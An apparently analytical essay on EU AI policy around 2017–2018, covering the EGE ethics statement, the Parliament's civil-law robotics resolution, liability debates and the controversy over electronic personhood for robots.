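# The 2018 EGE statement on AI in its EU policy setting: the Parliament's robotics resolution and the Commission's AI strategy

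## The EGE statement and the EU institutions around it

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) is a twenty-page paper by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), fifteen independent advisers to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). In the statement, adopted on 9 March 2018, the EGE proposed ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and asked for a public process that would lead to a common framework. The European Parliament had already asked the Commission, in a resolution passed on 16 February 2017, for civil law rules on robots. The governments of 24 Member States and Norway signed a Declaration of Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence on 10 April 2018. The Commission's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), followed on 25 April. None of these four documents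 is a law, and the institutions and governments that issued them had very different powers.

### Who proposes, who decides and who advises

Under the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020), the Parliament and the Council may adopt a legislative act only on a Commission proposal, unless the Treaties provide otherwise. The Council consists of one minister from each Member State. The European Council is a separate body of presidents and prime ministers that sets "general political directions and priorities". It has no legislative power, but it influences the Commission, whose President it nominates.

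Parliament therefore has to ask the Commission to propose a law when it wants one. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) allows such a request if a majority of all members of Parliament agree, not just a majority of those voting. The Commission can refuse, but it must give its reasons. The European Parliament has complained that, until 2019, most of the requests it had made since 2011 led to no appropriate proposal. The robotics resolution was such a request.

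The EGE is even further from lawmaking. It began as a panel of biotechnology advisers in 1991, and in 1997 the Commission replaced that panel with a group covering all of science and technology, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021). The group nearly lapsed in October 2015, before it had written about AI. Its funding was gone, its mandate was about to expire, and critics were accusing the Commission of neglecting it, according to Science Business's *Work of EU science ethics advisory group to continue next year* (2015). The Commission then extended the mandate and moved the group to its research department.

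The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016) sets out the terms of the new mandate, though a decision with the same title replaced it five days later. The Commission's President appoints up to fifteen members, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The Commission must agree to the group's work programme, including any subject the group picks for itself. The EGE's full product is an Opinion, which contains a survey of the science, an ethical analysis and recommendations, and is accompanied by a public round table. When the Commission needs advice sooner, the group can issue a short Statement, "to be followed if necessary by a fuller analysis". The AI paper was a Statement, and this quicker format may explain why it contains so many open questions. The Parliament can count on reasons when the Commission refuses a request, but the decision does not require the Commission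 to answer the EGE at all. According to the statement's disclaimer, Commission staff took part in preparing it, but it expresses the EGE's views and no official position of the Commission.

EUR-Lex's official summary, *The European Union's secondary law*, lists regulations, directives and decisions as binding acts, and describes resolutions and conclusions as "not intended to have legal effects". Under Article 288, in the European Union's *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, a directive obliges Member States to reach a given result but lets them choose the form and methods. One example is the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which made producers pay for damage from defective products. The AI strategy was a Commission communication, which presents new programmes and policies but has "no legal significance", according to the terminology service Gaois's entry for *communication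 from the Commission*. A declaration of cooperation, also missing from Article 288's list, is a political promise among governments. Any of these texts would change the law only if the Commission turned it into a proposal and the Parliament and the Council adopted that proposal.

### From a working group to a strategy, 2015–2018

- January 2015: the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee sets up a working group on legal questions about robotics and AI, according to a press release from the European Parliament.
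- 31 May 2016: Mady Delvaux, the committee's rapporteur (the member who drafts its text), delivers the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016).
- 27 January 2017: the committee submits the final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).
- 16 February 2017: the full Parliament adopts the resolution.
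- 30 March 2017: the Commission's President and its research commissioner appoint the fifteen members who will write the statement, as the Commission announced in *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017).
- 10 May 2017: the Commission reviews its digital market strategy in *A Connected Digital Single Market for All* (2017), with a passage on building AI capacities.
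- 19 October 2017: the European Council asks the Commission for a European approach to AI.
- 9 March 2018: the EGE adopts its statement.
- 10 April 2018: governments sign the Declaration.
- 25 April 2018: the Commission publishes its AI strategy.

The October 2017 entry matters most for judging the EGE's influence. The European Council (2017) said that a "Digital Europe" needs, among other things, "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends" such as AI and blockchain (a technology for shared digital ledgers). It wanted the EU to act while ensuring "a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards", and it invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. The European Council had therefore asked for a strategy that covered ethics almost five months before the EGE published anything on AI. The May review focused more on industry. The European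 Commission later described the review's aim as a leading position in AI technologies, platforms and applications, built on Europe's scientific and industrial strengths and its startups.

### The complaint about a patchwork

The EGE called the many existing efforts on AI ethics and regulation a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" that nobody was coordinating. It listed work by the engineers' association IEEE, the United Nations' telecommunication agency, and companies such as IBM and Microsoft, as well as a drafting process at the University of Montreal and the 23 Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories were mostly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry. Some national governments had passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had yet to address the matter.

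The EGE feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move their AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. It named no company that had done this, so the fear rests on a general expectation about how firms respond to uneven rules. It also feared that a few regions, disciplines or industries could dominate the debate and crowd out wider interests. To address these risks, it called on the Commission to launch and support a broad public deliberation on the values that societies want to build into these technologies. The deliberation was meant to produce a "common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework". The group offered to take part, but gave no timetable and did not say who should run the process.

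According to the EGE statement, the lack of a harmonised European approach had prompted the Parliament to call for measures to prepare the regulation of advanced robotics, including a guiding ethical framework. The footnote cites the Delvaux committee report, not the resolution the full Parliament later adopted. The statement does not mention electronic personhood, the resolution's idea of a legal status for the most sophisticated robots.

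### The argument from autonomy

That omission is curious, because the EGE's central argument is about what kind of thing a robot can be. In philosophy, the group wrote, autonomy means the capacity of human persons to legislate for themselves by formulating norms and rules, choosing among them and following them. This capacity typically involves self-awareness, self-consciousness and authorship of one's own conduct according to reasons and values. But in the technical literature and in public debate, the word has come to mean a high degree of automation and of independence from human operators. The EGE concluded that only human beings can have autonomy in the ethical sense. It called applying the term to machines "somewhat of a misnomer", which is why "autonomous" is in quotation marks in the statement's title.

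The EGE then argued that an artefact that is not autonomous in the ethical sense, however advanced, cannot have the moral standing of the human person or inherit human dignity. Because dignity is also the foundation of human rights, the group held that meaningful human intervention must be possible in matters that concern human beings. It considered it unethical to manage people the way one manages objects or data, even if engineers could build a system to do so.

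In the last step, the EGE treats being able and willing to take responsibility, and to attribute it to others, as part of what it is to be a person. It holds that moral, social and legal institutions all rest on that conception. The group used "responsibility" broadly, to cover causing an outcome, having to account for it, having to compensate for damage, deserving praise or blame, and the duties of a social role. It held that people cannot shift responsibility to a machine in any of these senses. The EGE therefore endorsed "meaningful human control", a principle first proposed for weapons, under which humans and not computers ultimately stay in control and so remain morally responsible.

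The argument depends most on its first step, which has the least support. If autonomy is by definition a capacity of human persons, it follows from the definition alone that machines lack it. Someone could accept the list of features (self-awareness, reasons, values) and still ask why no future machine could have them, and the EGE offered no argument on that point. This hardly mattered for the systems of 2018. The link from autonomy to dignity is also weaker than it seems. Infants cannot legislate for themselves either, and the group's own first principle treats dignity as an "inherent human state", which would not depend on any such capacity.

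Ruling out the machine as the responsible party also leaves a practical gap, because it does not identify which human is responsible, especially where nobody had effective control. The EGE asked whether people would end up as moral "crumple zones", placed in the system just to absorb liability, but it left the question open.

Moral standing does not settle legal status. Companies own assets and pay damages without any claim to human dignity. The EGE came close to rejecting electronic personhood when it said that no one can shift the duty to compensate to a machine, but it did not state that conclusion. The EGE and the Parliament did not differ much over the word "autonomy". The committee report published by the European Parliament had already described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature".

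### The nine principles

The EGE also thought that public debate about self-driving cars focused too narrowly on the "trolley problem", a thought experiment about unavoidable accidents in which people die whatever the choice. It objected that this focus invites a calculating approach and ignores the earlier design decisions that led to the predicament. It wanted ordinary software to receive similar attention, and asked whether people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine.

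Its own list of principles is accordingly wide. The group drew all nine from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- Human dignity: limits on how algorithms may classify people, and on leading people to believe that a machine is a human being.
- Autonomy: human control over these systems and knowledge about them, including the choice of whether, when and how to delegate a decision.
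- Responsibility: development and use only for the global social and environmental good, as democratic deliberation determines it, with precaution about risks.
- Justice, equity and solidarity: equal access, fair sharing of benefits, and early detection of discriminatory bias in data.
- Democracy: public debate on key regulatory decisions, and protection of pluralism against technologies that manipulate political choice.
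- Rule of law and accountability: access to redress, and clarity about who is liable when a system causes damage.
- Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity: safety for users and surroundings, robustness against hacking, and emotional safety in dealing with machines, with strict tests before release.
- Data protection and privacy: informed consent and freedom from surveillance. The group also suggested considering a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be profiled or nudged.
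- Sustainability: priority for environmental protection and for the prospects of future generations.

Some of these come close to rules a legislator could write, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine, while others are aims that few would oppose. The EGE did not rank them or explain how to settle conflicts between them, though it had faulted the trolley debate for neglecting how to weigh conflicting values and who should do so. A later survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, describes a young field with no authoritative overviews and calls the statement "a promising outline".

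The EGE presented the principles as a first step towards guidelines that might later support global standards and legislation. It asked the Commission to investigate which existing legal instruments could deal with the problems it had raised and whether new ones were required, but it did not draft any rules or propose a regulator. Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft philosopher whom TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identifies as the statement's sole rapporteur, went further at a science conference in Toulouse that July. *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines* (Roberts, 2018) reports that he wanted "an elaborate system of institutions" for AI, modelled on those for food, aviation and traffic, whose tasks would include inspection, testing and certification.

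## The Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics and the Commission's response

The Parliament asked for an EU agency for robotics and AI more than a year before van den Hoven called for new institutions. The agency was one request in a long resolution mainly about civil liability, meaning who has to pay when a robot causes damage.

### From the draft to the plenary vote

In the draft of 31 May 2016, Delvaux answered that question by making strict liability the rule, so that an injured person would have to prove the damage and its cause but not fault. Six other committees then gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that archives parliamentary files, lists 926 amendments. The Legal Affairs Committee approved the text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The approved text no longer made strict liability the rule, and the committee instead asked the Commission to compare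 it with an alternative.

Some of the press was more interested in jobs. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists a EurActiv headline from that day about lawmakers wanting "free cash" to counter "job-killer robots". In its report to plenary, the European Parliament's committee had proposed a debate on new employment models, including a possible general basic income. It also wanted to examine a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for using them, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs.

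These ideas met resistance in the plenary debate of 15 February, recorded in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). Delvaux argued that a universal income should be studied because nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. Kaja Kallas, who spoke for the industry committee, replied that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the robot makers' federation, the IFR, argued that automation creates jobs by raising productivity, and pointed to the German car industry.

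The next day the plenary struck out both passages. It also removed a request for a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers. The official minutes, published in Polish as the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), give these results:

| Text put to the vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on employment models and basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Struck out |
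| Recital on lost jobs and a robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 | Struck out |
| Recital on wealth concentrating in few hands | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
| Amendment to delete electronic personhood | 285 | 313 | 20 | Failed |
| The word "strictly" in recital AD, on liability | 451 | 138 | 20 | Kept |
| Whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 | Adopted |

The minutes also confirm the final vote reported in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and other press reports, which was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, in its Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats that figure. Those numbers belong to the separate vote on a single word.

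The resolution passed with only 20 votes to spare, because Article 225 requires a majority of all members, which was then 376 of 751. According to the roll call in the European Parliament's minutes, almost all Social Democrats and most of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) voted in favour, while most liberals voted against and most of the conservative ECR group abstained. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported that Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate. The EPP and the liberals had requested the separate vote on basic income, but Delvaux also needed the EPP's votes to pass the rest of the resolution.

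### Why a robot that learns might leave nobody to sue

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) argues for new liability rules in recitals AB to AI, which are among the lettered reasons that precede its requests. It starts from the idea that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. The law still treats the robot as a tool because a robot cannot be liable, so anyone who is hurt must find a human to hold liable.

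Existing rules offered two main ways to hold someone liable for harm caused by a robot. The first was to trace the robot's behaviour to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. The second was the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which made producers liable even if they had not been negligent, but required the injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and that the defect caused the damage.

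The Parliament was concerned that a robot's ability to learn could defeat claims against both its owner and its manufacturer. In its words, such robots learn "from their own variable experience" and act in a "unique and unforeseeable manner". Suppose that a household robot adapts to its owner over several months and then injures a visitor. The owner may not have been able to foresee what it would do, and the manufacturer can argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behaviour in the owner's home. The visitor might therefore have no successful claim against either.

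The resolution overstates a real problem. In recital AF, the Parliament asserted that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions. Two recitals earlier, it had conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, which would give the visitor someone to sue. (The Parliament voted separately on the word "strictly" in that recital.) Whether there is a gap therefore depends on how much strict liability a country's law already contains.

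The Parliament also described the 1985 directive too narrowly, as covering only "manufacturing defects". Under the directive, a product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, and a robot designed so that it could learn to injure visitors might well fail that test. The harder obstacles were practical, since an ordinary claimant would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system, and a producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale.

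The Parliament said contract law had the same problem, because machines able to choose their counterparts and negotiate terms would make traditional rules "inapplicable". It gave little argument for this. A court could easily find that a company that sets up software to buy goods on its behalf has decided to be bound by what the software buys.

### Strict liability or risk management

The European Parliament asked the Commission for an in-depth evaluation of two approaches to liability for harm caused by robots. Under strict liability, a visitor injured by a robot would have to show only that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury. A "risk management" approach would focus on the person who was able, under certain circumstances, "to minimise risks and deal with negative impacts", even if that person had not been negligent. This might be the manufacturer if better software would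 have prevented the accident, or the owner if the robot should never have been running near visitors.

Strict liability and risk management are less clearly rivals than the resolution implies. Strict liability settles only what an injured person must prove, and risk management settles only who must pay, so a law could combine them by making whoever best controls the risk strictly liable. Risk management on its own could be expensive for victims, since a court might have to work out what each party could have done before anyone received compensation.

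Strict liability also had opponents. Kallas objected in the European Parliament's debate that people cannot be "active and empowered" users if all responsibility shifts to manufacturers or to robots. The objection has some merit, because owners who never pay for accidents have less reason to be careful. But strict liability need not fall entirely on the manufacturer, and many countries already hold the keepers of cars strictly liable.

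Paragraph 56 adds that, once the responsible parties are known, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The greater a robot's capacity to learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The Parliament cautioned against confusing skills that come from training with those that depend strictly on the robot's own ability to learn.

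It is hard to see how a court would apply this. The first part increases the trainer's share of responsibility as the robot becomes more autonomous, but the distinction at the end seems to reduce it for anything the robot learned alone. The paragraph does not say who bears the rest or define the trainer, who could be an engineer at the manufacturer or an owner showing the robot around the kitchen. It concludes that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". The liberals requested a separate vote on those words, and the plenary kept them.

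The Parliament did not want the law to reduce a victim's compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a machine had caused the harm, whichever approach the Commission chose. It also asked the Commission to study compulsory insurance, compensation funds and electronic personhood.

### A definition, a register, an agency and a charter

To decide which machines the new rules would cover, the European Parliament asked for common EU definitions based on five characteristics of a smart robot:

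- It acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction, though this criterion is optional.
- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

The third criterion excludes pure software. A program that refuses someone a loan or gives bad medical advice would not count as a smart robot because it has no body, even though the resolution refers throughout to "robotics and AI". Making learning optional is also odd, because the case for new liability rules depended on robots being able to learn. The annex repeats the list with only four items, omitting the criterion that a robot is not alive, and no longer marks learning as optional.

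The definition would also have supported an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to categories where registration was "relevant and necessary". The Parliament wanted the Commission to work out the criteria and investigate whether a new European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence should run the register. The agency would mainly have given public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. It was to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, who would monitor robots across sectors, identify standards for best practice and recommend regulation where appropriate. This proposal was more modest than the inspection and certification system van den Hoven later had in mind.

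The annexed Charter on Robotics contains a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. Engineers should follow four principles: act in people's best interests, do no harm, respect people's informed choices about dealing with robots, and distribute the benefits fairly. The committees should be independent of the research they review and include lay views as well as scientific, legal and philosophical expertise.

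The licences are lists of instructions. No authority would issue them, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking them. Designers should build in "kill switches", make a robot's decisions traceable, and make sure people can recognise it as a robot. They should also get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent. Some of this would be a sensible basis for binding rules. Other parts are unworkable if taken literally, such as the instruction to obtain informed consent before "any man-machine interaction", which would bar a delivery robot from passing a pedestrian who had not consented.

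Several of these ideas reappear in the EGE's statement, including human control over machines and the duty not to pass a robot off as a person. The Parliament also asked for "a structured public dialogue" on the consequences of the technology, a year before the EGE called for public deliberation. The ideas were evidently in circulation before the EGE wrote its statement, though it may not have borrowed any of them from the Parliament.

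### The Commission's answers

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, gave the Commission's first answer during the European Parliament's debate. He praised the report but avoided committing to its central request. He said EU law already applied to robots, citing rules on machinery, product safety and data protection among others. The Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems, evaluating the Product Liability Directive against new technologies, and planning cross-border road corridors for testing automated cars. Moedas wanted any legislation to be technologically neutral. He said the Parliament's proposals would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could decide whether new laws were necessary.

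His opening speech did not mention the register or the agency. Two members who spoke for other committees also had doubts about new institutions and rules. Dita Charanzová, for the internal market committee, rejected an agency outright. Michał Boni, for the civil liberties committee, said it was not the time for strong regulation and preferred a code of conduct approved by everyone involved.

In his speech, Moedas said that progress in this area had to follow an ethical approach based on the values in the EU Treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the same two sources the resolution used for its ethical framework. The Commission had publicly adopted this approach six weeks before the EGE's new members took up their posts, although the EGE later developed it in far more detail.

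The Commission replied in writing in May 2017 (SP(2017)310) and declined to create the agency. It left the liability question open. On 25 April 2018, fourteen months after the Parliament had asked for a directive, the Commission published a staff working document on liability for emerging digital technologies, SWD(2018) 137, alongside its AI strategy. The document was a first survey of where existing European and national rules might cause difficulties, and it did not propose a law.

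### The liability request from 2018 to 2026

An expert group appointed by the Commission came closer to answering the Parliament's question in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). For technologies that expose the public to serious risk, it favoured strict liability for the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. This combined the two approaches the Parliament had wanted compared. In a new request for legislation in October 2020, the Parliament chose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of other AI systems.

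On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, neither of which made operators strictly liable. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis for claims but made them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it later that year.

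The other proposal became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It covers software, whether or not it is part of a physical product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also addresses many of the Parliament's 2017 concerns. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under their control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely.

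The visitor injured by the household robot would therefore have a much better claim against the manufacturer than in 2017. The robot would still have to be defective, although a court can sometimes presume that it was. Claims against an owner or operator, which the AI Liability Directive was meant to make easier, still depend mostly on national law. The new product liability directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on its own, so the person whom a program wrongly refuses a loan would have to claim under another law. It also has nothing like the sliding scale in paragraph 56.

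Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products, so courts may apply them for years to claims over robots already in use. If a Member State misses the deadline, an injured person there could not normally enforce the directive against a private manufacturer.

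## Electronic personhood for robots: the proposal and the objections

Electronic personhood was the last of six options that the Parliament listed in paragraph 59 of its robotics resolution. An electronic person would be a robot that itself owes compensation for the damage it causes. A victim cannot collect compensation from a robot that owns nothing, so the idea makes sense only together with the other five options, most of which concern where the money would come from.

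### The six options in paragraph 59

The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robot, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for accidents no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund, or who joins the others in buying insurance;
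- (d) either one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category, with either a single fee when a robot goes on sale or regular payments over its lifetime;
- (e) a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid in and the limits on liability for property damage;
- (f) "in the long run", a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

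Option (b) says that the fund would "not only" cover uninsured damage, but the matching "but also" clause is missing. In Delvaux's draft of May 2016, published by the European Parliament, that clause would have let the fund allow "various financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. With this clause, the scheme looks much like a small company. The contributors put in capital and risk no more than that, the robot's earnings add to it, and outsiders can use a public register to see how much they can hope to recover. Without the clause, the electronic person has insurance and contributions but no obvious income of its own.

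The Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" in the impact assessment for a future law, and gave electronic personhood, option (f), as one of six examples. The annex, which sets out what the requested directive should contain, includes compulsory insurance and a fund but not personhood. The directive was meant to cover developments foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, and under paragraph 56 responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being. Even so, the plenary only narrowly voted to keep option (f).

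Delvaux's draft had gone further. It proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" and did not include the words "in the long run". It also called it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status, and raised the question of whether they were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects.

The draft also helps to explain the odd sliding scale in paragraph 56. Delvaux originally wrote that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear, and the electronic person was the obvious candidate to bear the rest. The final text reversed the scale, so that greater autonomy increases the trainer's responsibility, and added that, at least at the present stage, responsibility must lie with a human.

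### An invented accident

Suppose that a gardening robot sets fire to a neighbour's house and does EUR 1.5 million of damage. The robot is an electronic person whose only asset is a fund capped at EUR 1 million. (The robot and the figures are invented.) Who bears the loss depends on what the law does about the humans involved:

| Rule | Who pays the neighbour | Left with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
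| Electronic person; contributors have limited liability | Fund: EUR 1 million | EUR 0.5 million |
| Electronic person; producer also strictly liable for the rest | Fund: EUR 1 million; producer: EUR 0.5 million | Nothing |
| No electronic person; producer strictly liable without a cap | Producer: EUR 1.5 million | Nothing |

The last two rows hold only if the producer is solvent or insured. The producer would probably raise prices to cover the cost, so robot buyers would pay for the fire instead of the robot's neighbours.

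The neighbour loses half a million euros because option (c) limits liability, not because it makes the robot a person. A legislator could limit the humans' liability without making any robot a person, or could create electronic persons and keep the humans liable as well. Paragraph 59 does not specify which combination the Parliament had in mind, and several of the objections to personhood depend on which one it was.

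If the fire had injured the neighbour, and the EUR 1.5 million were the cost of lifelong care, paragraph 52 would rule out the cap. It bars paying victims less because a machine caused the harm, and the only exception is property damage. The 2016 draft made the same distinction in option (c), which capped only property damage claims at the limit of the fund.

But forbidding a legal cap does not add money to the fund. If the neighbour had a valid claim for EUR 1.5 million against an electronic person that owned EUR 1 million, the neighbour would still be EUR 0.5 million short unless an insurer or a human was also liable.

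### Who would still have a reason to be careful

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups, opposed legal personality for robots in an opinion adopted on 31 May 2017, within four months of the resolution. The vote was 159 to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish text of the opinion, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (EESC, 2017). Before the vote, Robohub (2017) had announced a debate with conflicting views on the question.

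The EESC's main objection was moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else bears the cost. Liability law is supposed to prevent accidents as well as pay for them. In a January 2019 position paper restating its adopted opinions, the EESC argued that legal personality would "hollow out" this preventive effect on AI developers and users, and would create opportunities for abuse. For example, if the gardening robot's producer can never lose more than its contribution to the fund, it has little financial reason to prevent the worst fires. A firm could also abuse the system by giving its most dangerous work to robots with almost nothing in their funds.

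A defender can reply that contributions could rise with a producer's accident record, as car insurance premiums do. That would restore some of the incentive, though only for damage below the cap. Delvaux mentioned the criticism in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018) and did not dispute it.

Kaja Kallas made a related point in the plenary debate. According to The Parliament Magazine, she complained that both strict liability and electronic personality would shift responsibility away from users. Her complaint is stronger against electronic personality, because strict liability still gives some person or company a reason to take care. Option (a) partly answers it, since owners who had to insure their robots would pay for carelessness through their premiums.

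Some critics suspected that manufacturers were behind the idea of electronic personhood. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, Delcker (2018) quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called it "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delcker did find some manufacturers among its supporters, but the German engineering federation VDMA, one of the manufacturers' main associations, had opposed it as early as June 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran VDMA's robotics department, said electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the scheme would be "very bureaucratic" and would stunt the industry.

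### Whether a machine can be responsible

COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, objected to the concept itself. It argued that responsibility rooted in legal personality requires some capacity for freedom, and that "Freedom is more than autonomy". It also feared that robots with legal personality might later claim a full range of rights in other areas of law. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, raised a similar concern on the day of the plenary vote. In his explanation of vote, included in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), he said that human rights belong to humans alone and that ascribing them to AI goes against the order of creation.

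The usual reply is that companies have no freedom of their own either, yet courts regularly order them to pay damages. Delcker traces the legal device to Pope Innocent IV, who granted personhood to monasteries in the thirteenth century, so the bishops of COMECE are objecting to a device their own Church used. COMECE could answer that free people run a monastery. That is a fair answer, but the question then becomes whether anyone is in charge of the robot. The objection about rights is weaker, because legislators can choose which capacities to grant, as they do with companies, which can own buildings but cannot marry or vote.

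COMECE also rejected liability rules modelled on those for animals, arguing that they would place robots among "the living". This objection seems misplaced, because such rules make the keeper liable, and COMECE wanted humans to be liable. The robot ethicist Kate Darling used the animal comparison to argue against personhood, telling Gizmodo that nobody holds a cat legally responsible even though it also makes autonomous decisions.

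Of the critics, COMECE comes closest to the EGE, which argued from moral responsibility to much the same conclusion without naming electronic personhood. The EGE's argument is in one way stronger than the EESC's, because it would still hold if every robot had a fund large enough to pay every victim and if contributions gave producers exactly the right incentives. Those conditions would remove most of the EESC's objections.

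The EGE's objection is also easier to avoid. Someone who thinks of an electronic person as a label for a pool of money can agree with everything the EGE wrote about moral responsibility and still deny that paying a victim from the pool shifts any of that responsibility. The EGE did not discuss this version of electronic personhood.

### Nevejans's dilemma and the open letter

*European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study commissioned by the Parliament's own Legal Affairs Committee, had already called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, the law has to treat a machine without consciousness or will as an actor, which she considered impossible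 then and probably for a long time to come.

She also asked which rights such a person would have, and whether an agricultural robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. These were fair questions when she wrote, because the 2016 draft she was reviewing gave electronic persons unspecified rights and mentioned possible payments to robots. The adopted text mentions only the duty to compensate for damage.

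The first half of her dilemma would also count against companies. Every company has humans behind it, but companies are still useful because they keep the assets of a business separate from those of its owners. Her more practical point is harder to answer. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than personhood, and paragraph 59 already included both.

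Nevejans then led the effort behind an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. It began with 156 signatories from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and company heads, and had 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories wanted EU rules on robotics but called an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as quoted in Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*.

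They first attacked the premise that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They wrote that this belief overestimated even the most advanced robots and came partly from science fiction. This criticism of the resolution's claim that traditional liability rules "will not suffice" was justified. It is a weaker objection to option (f), because what robots could do in 2018 does little to determine whether a status meant for the long run is worth studying.

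The signatories then rejected three possible legal models, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces:

- A natural person: the robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- A company: this model requires humans who represent and direct the legal person, and a robot has none.
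- A trust, the English-law arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit: it is complicated, would leave the liability question unsolved, and would still need a human trustee.

The sociologist James Hughes disputed the first argument, telling Gizmodo that it was circular to say that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. In any case, the Parliament had not proposed to treat robots as natural persons.

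The other two arguments are in tension, because one rejects the company model for lacking a human behind the robot, while the other rejects the trust model partly for still needing one. On a charitable reading, they repeat Nevejans's dilemma: if the scheme needs a human anyway, the law may as well hold that human liable. But the law could also require every electronic person to have a human administrator, as it requires companies to have directors.

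At a seminar on the letter, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status at all, according to a RENFORCE Blog post by a Utrecht University researcher who signed the letter after the seminar. The Parliament had based its request on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. Creating a new kind of person in civil law is hard to present as harmonisation, and redesigning the fund would not change that.

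### Personality as an accounting device

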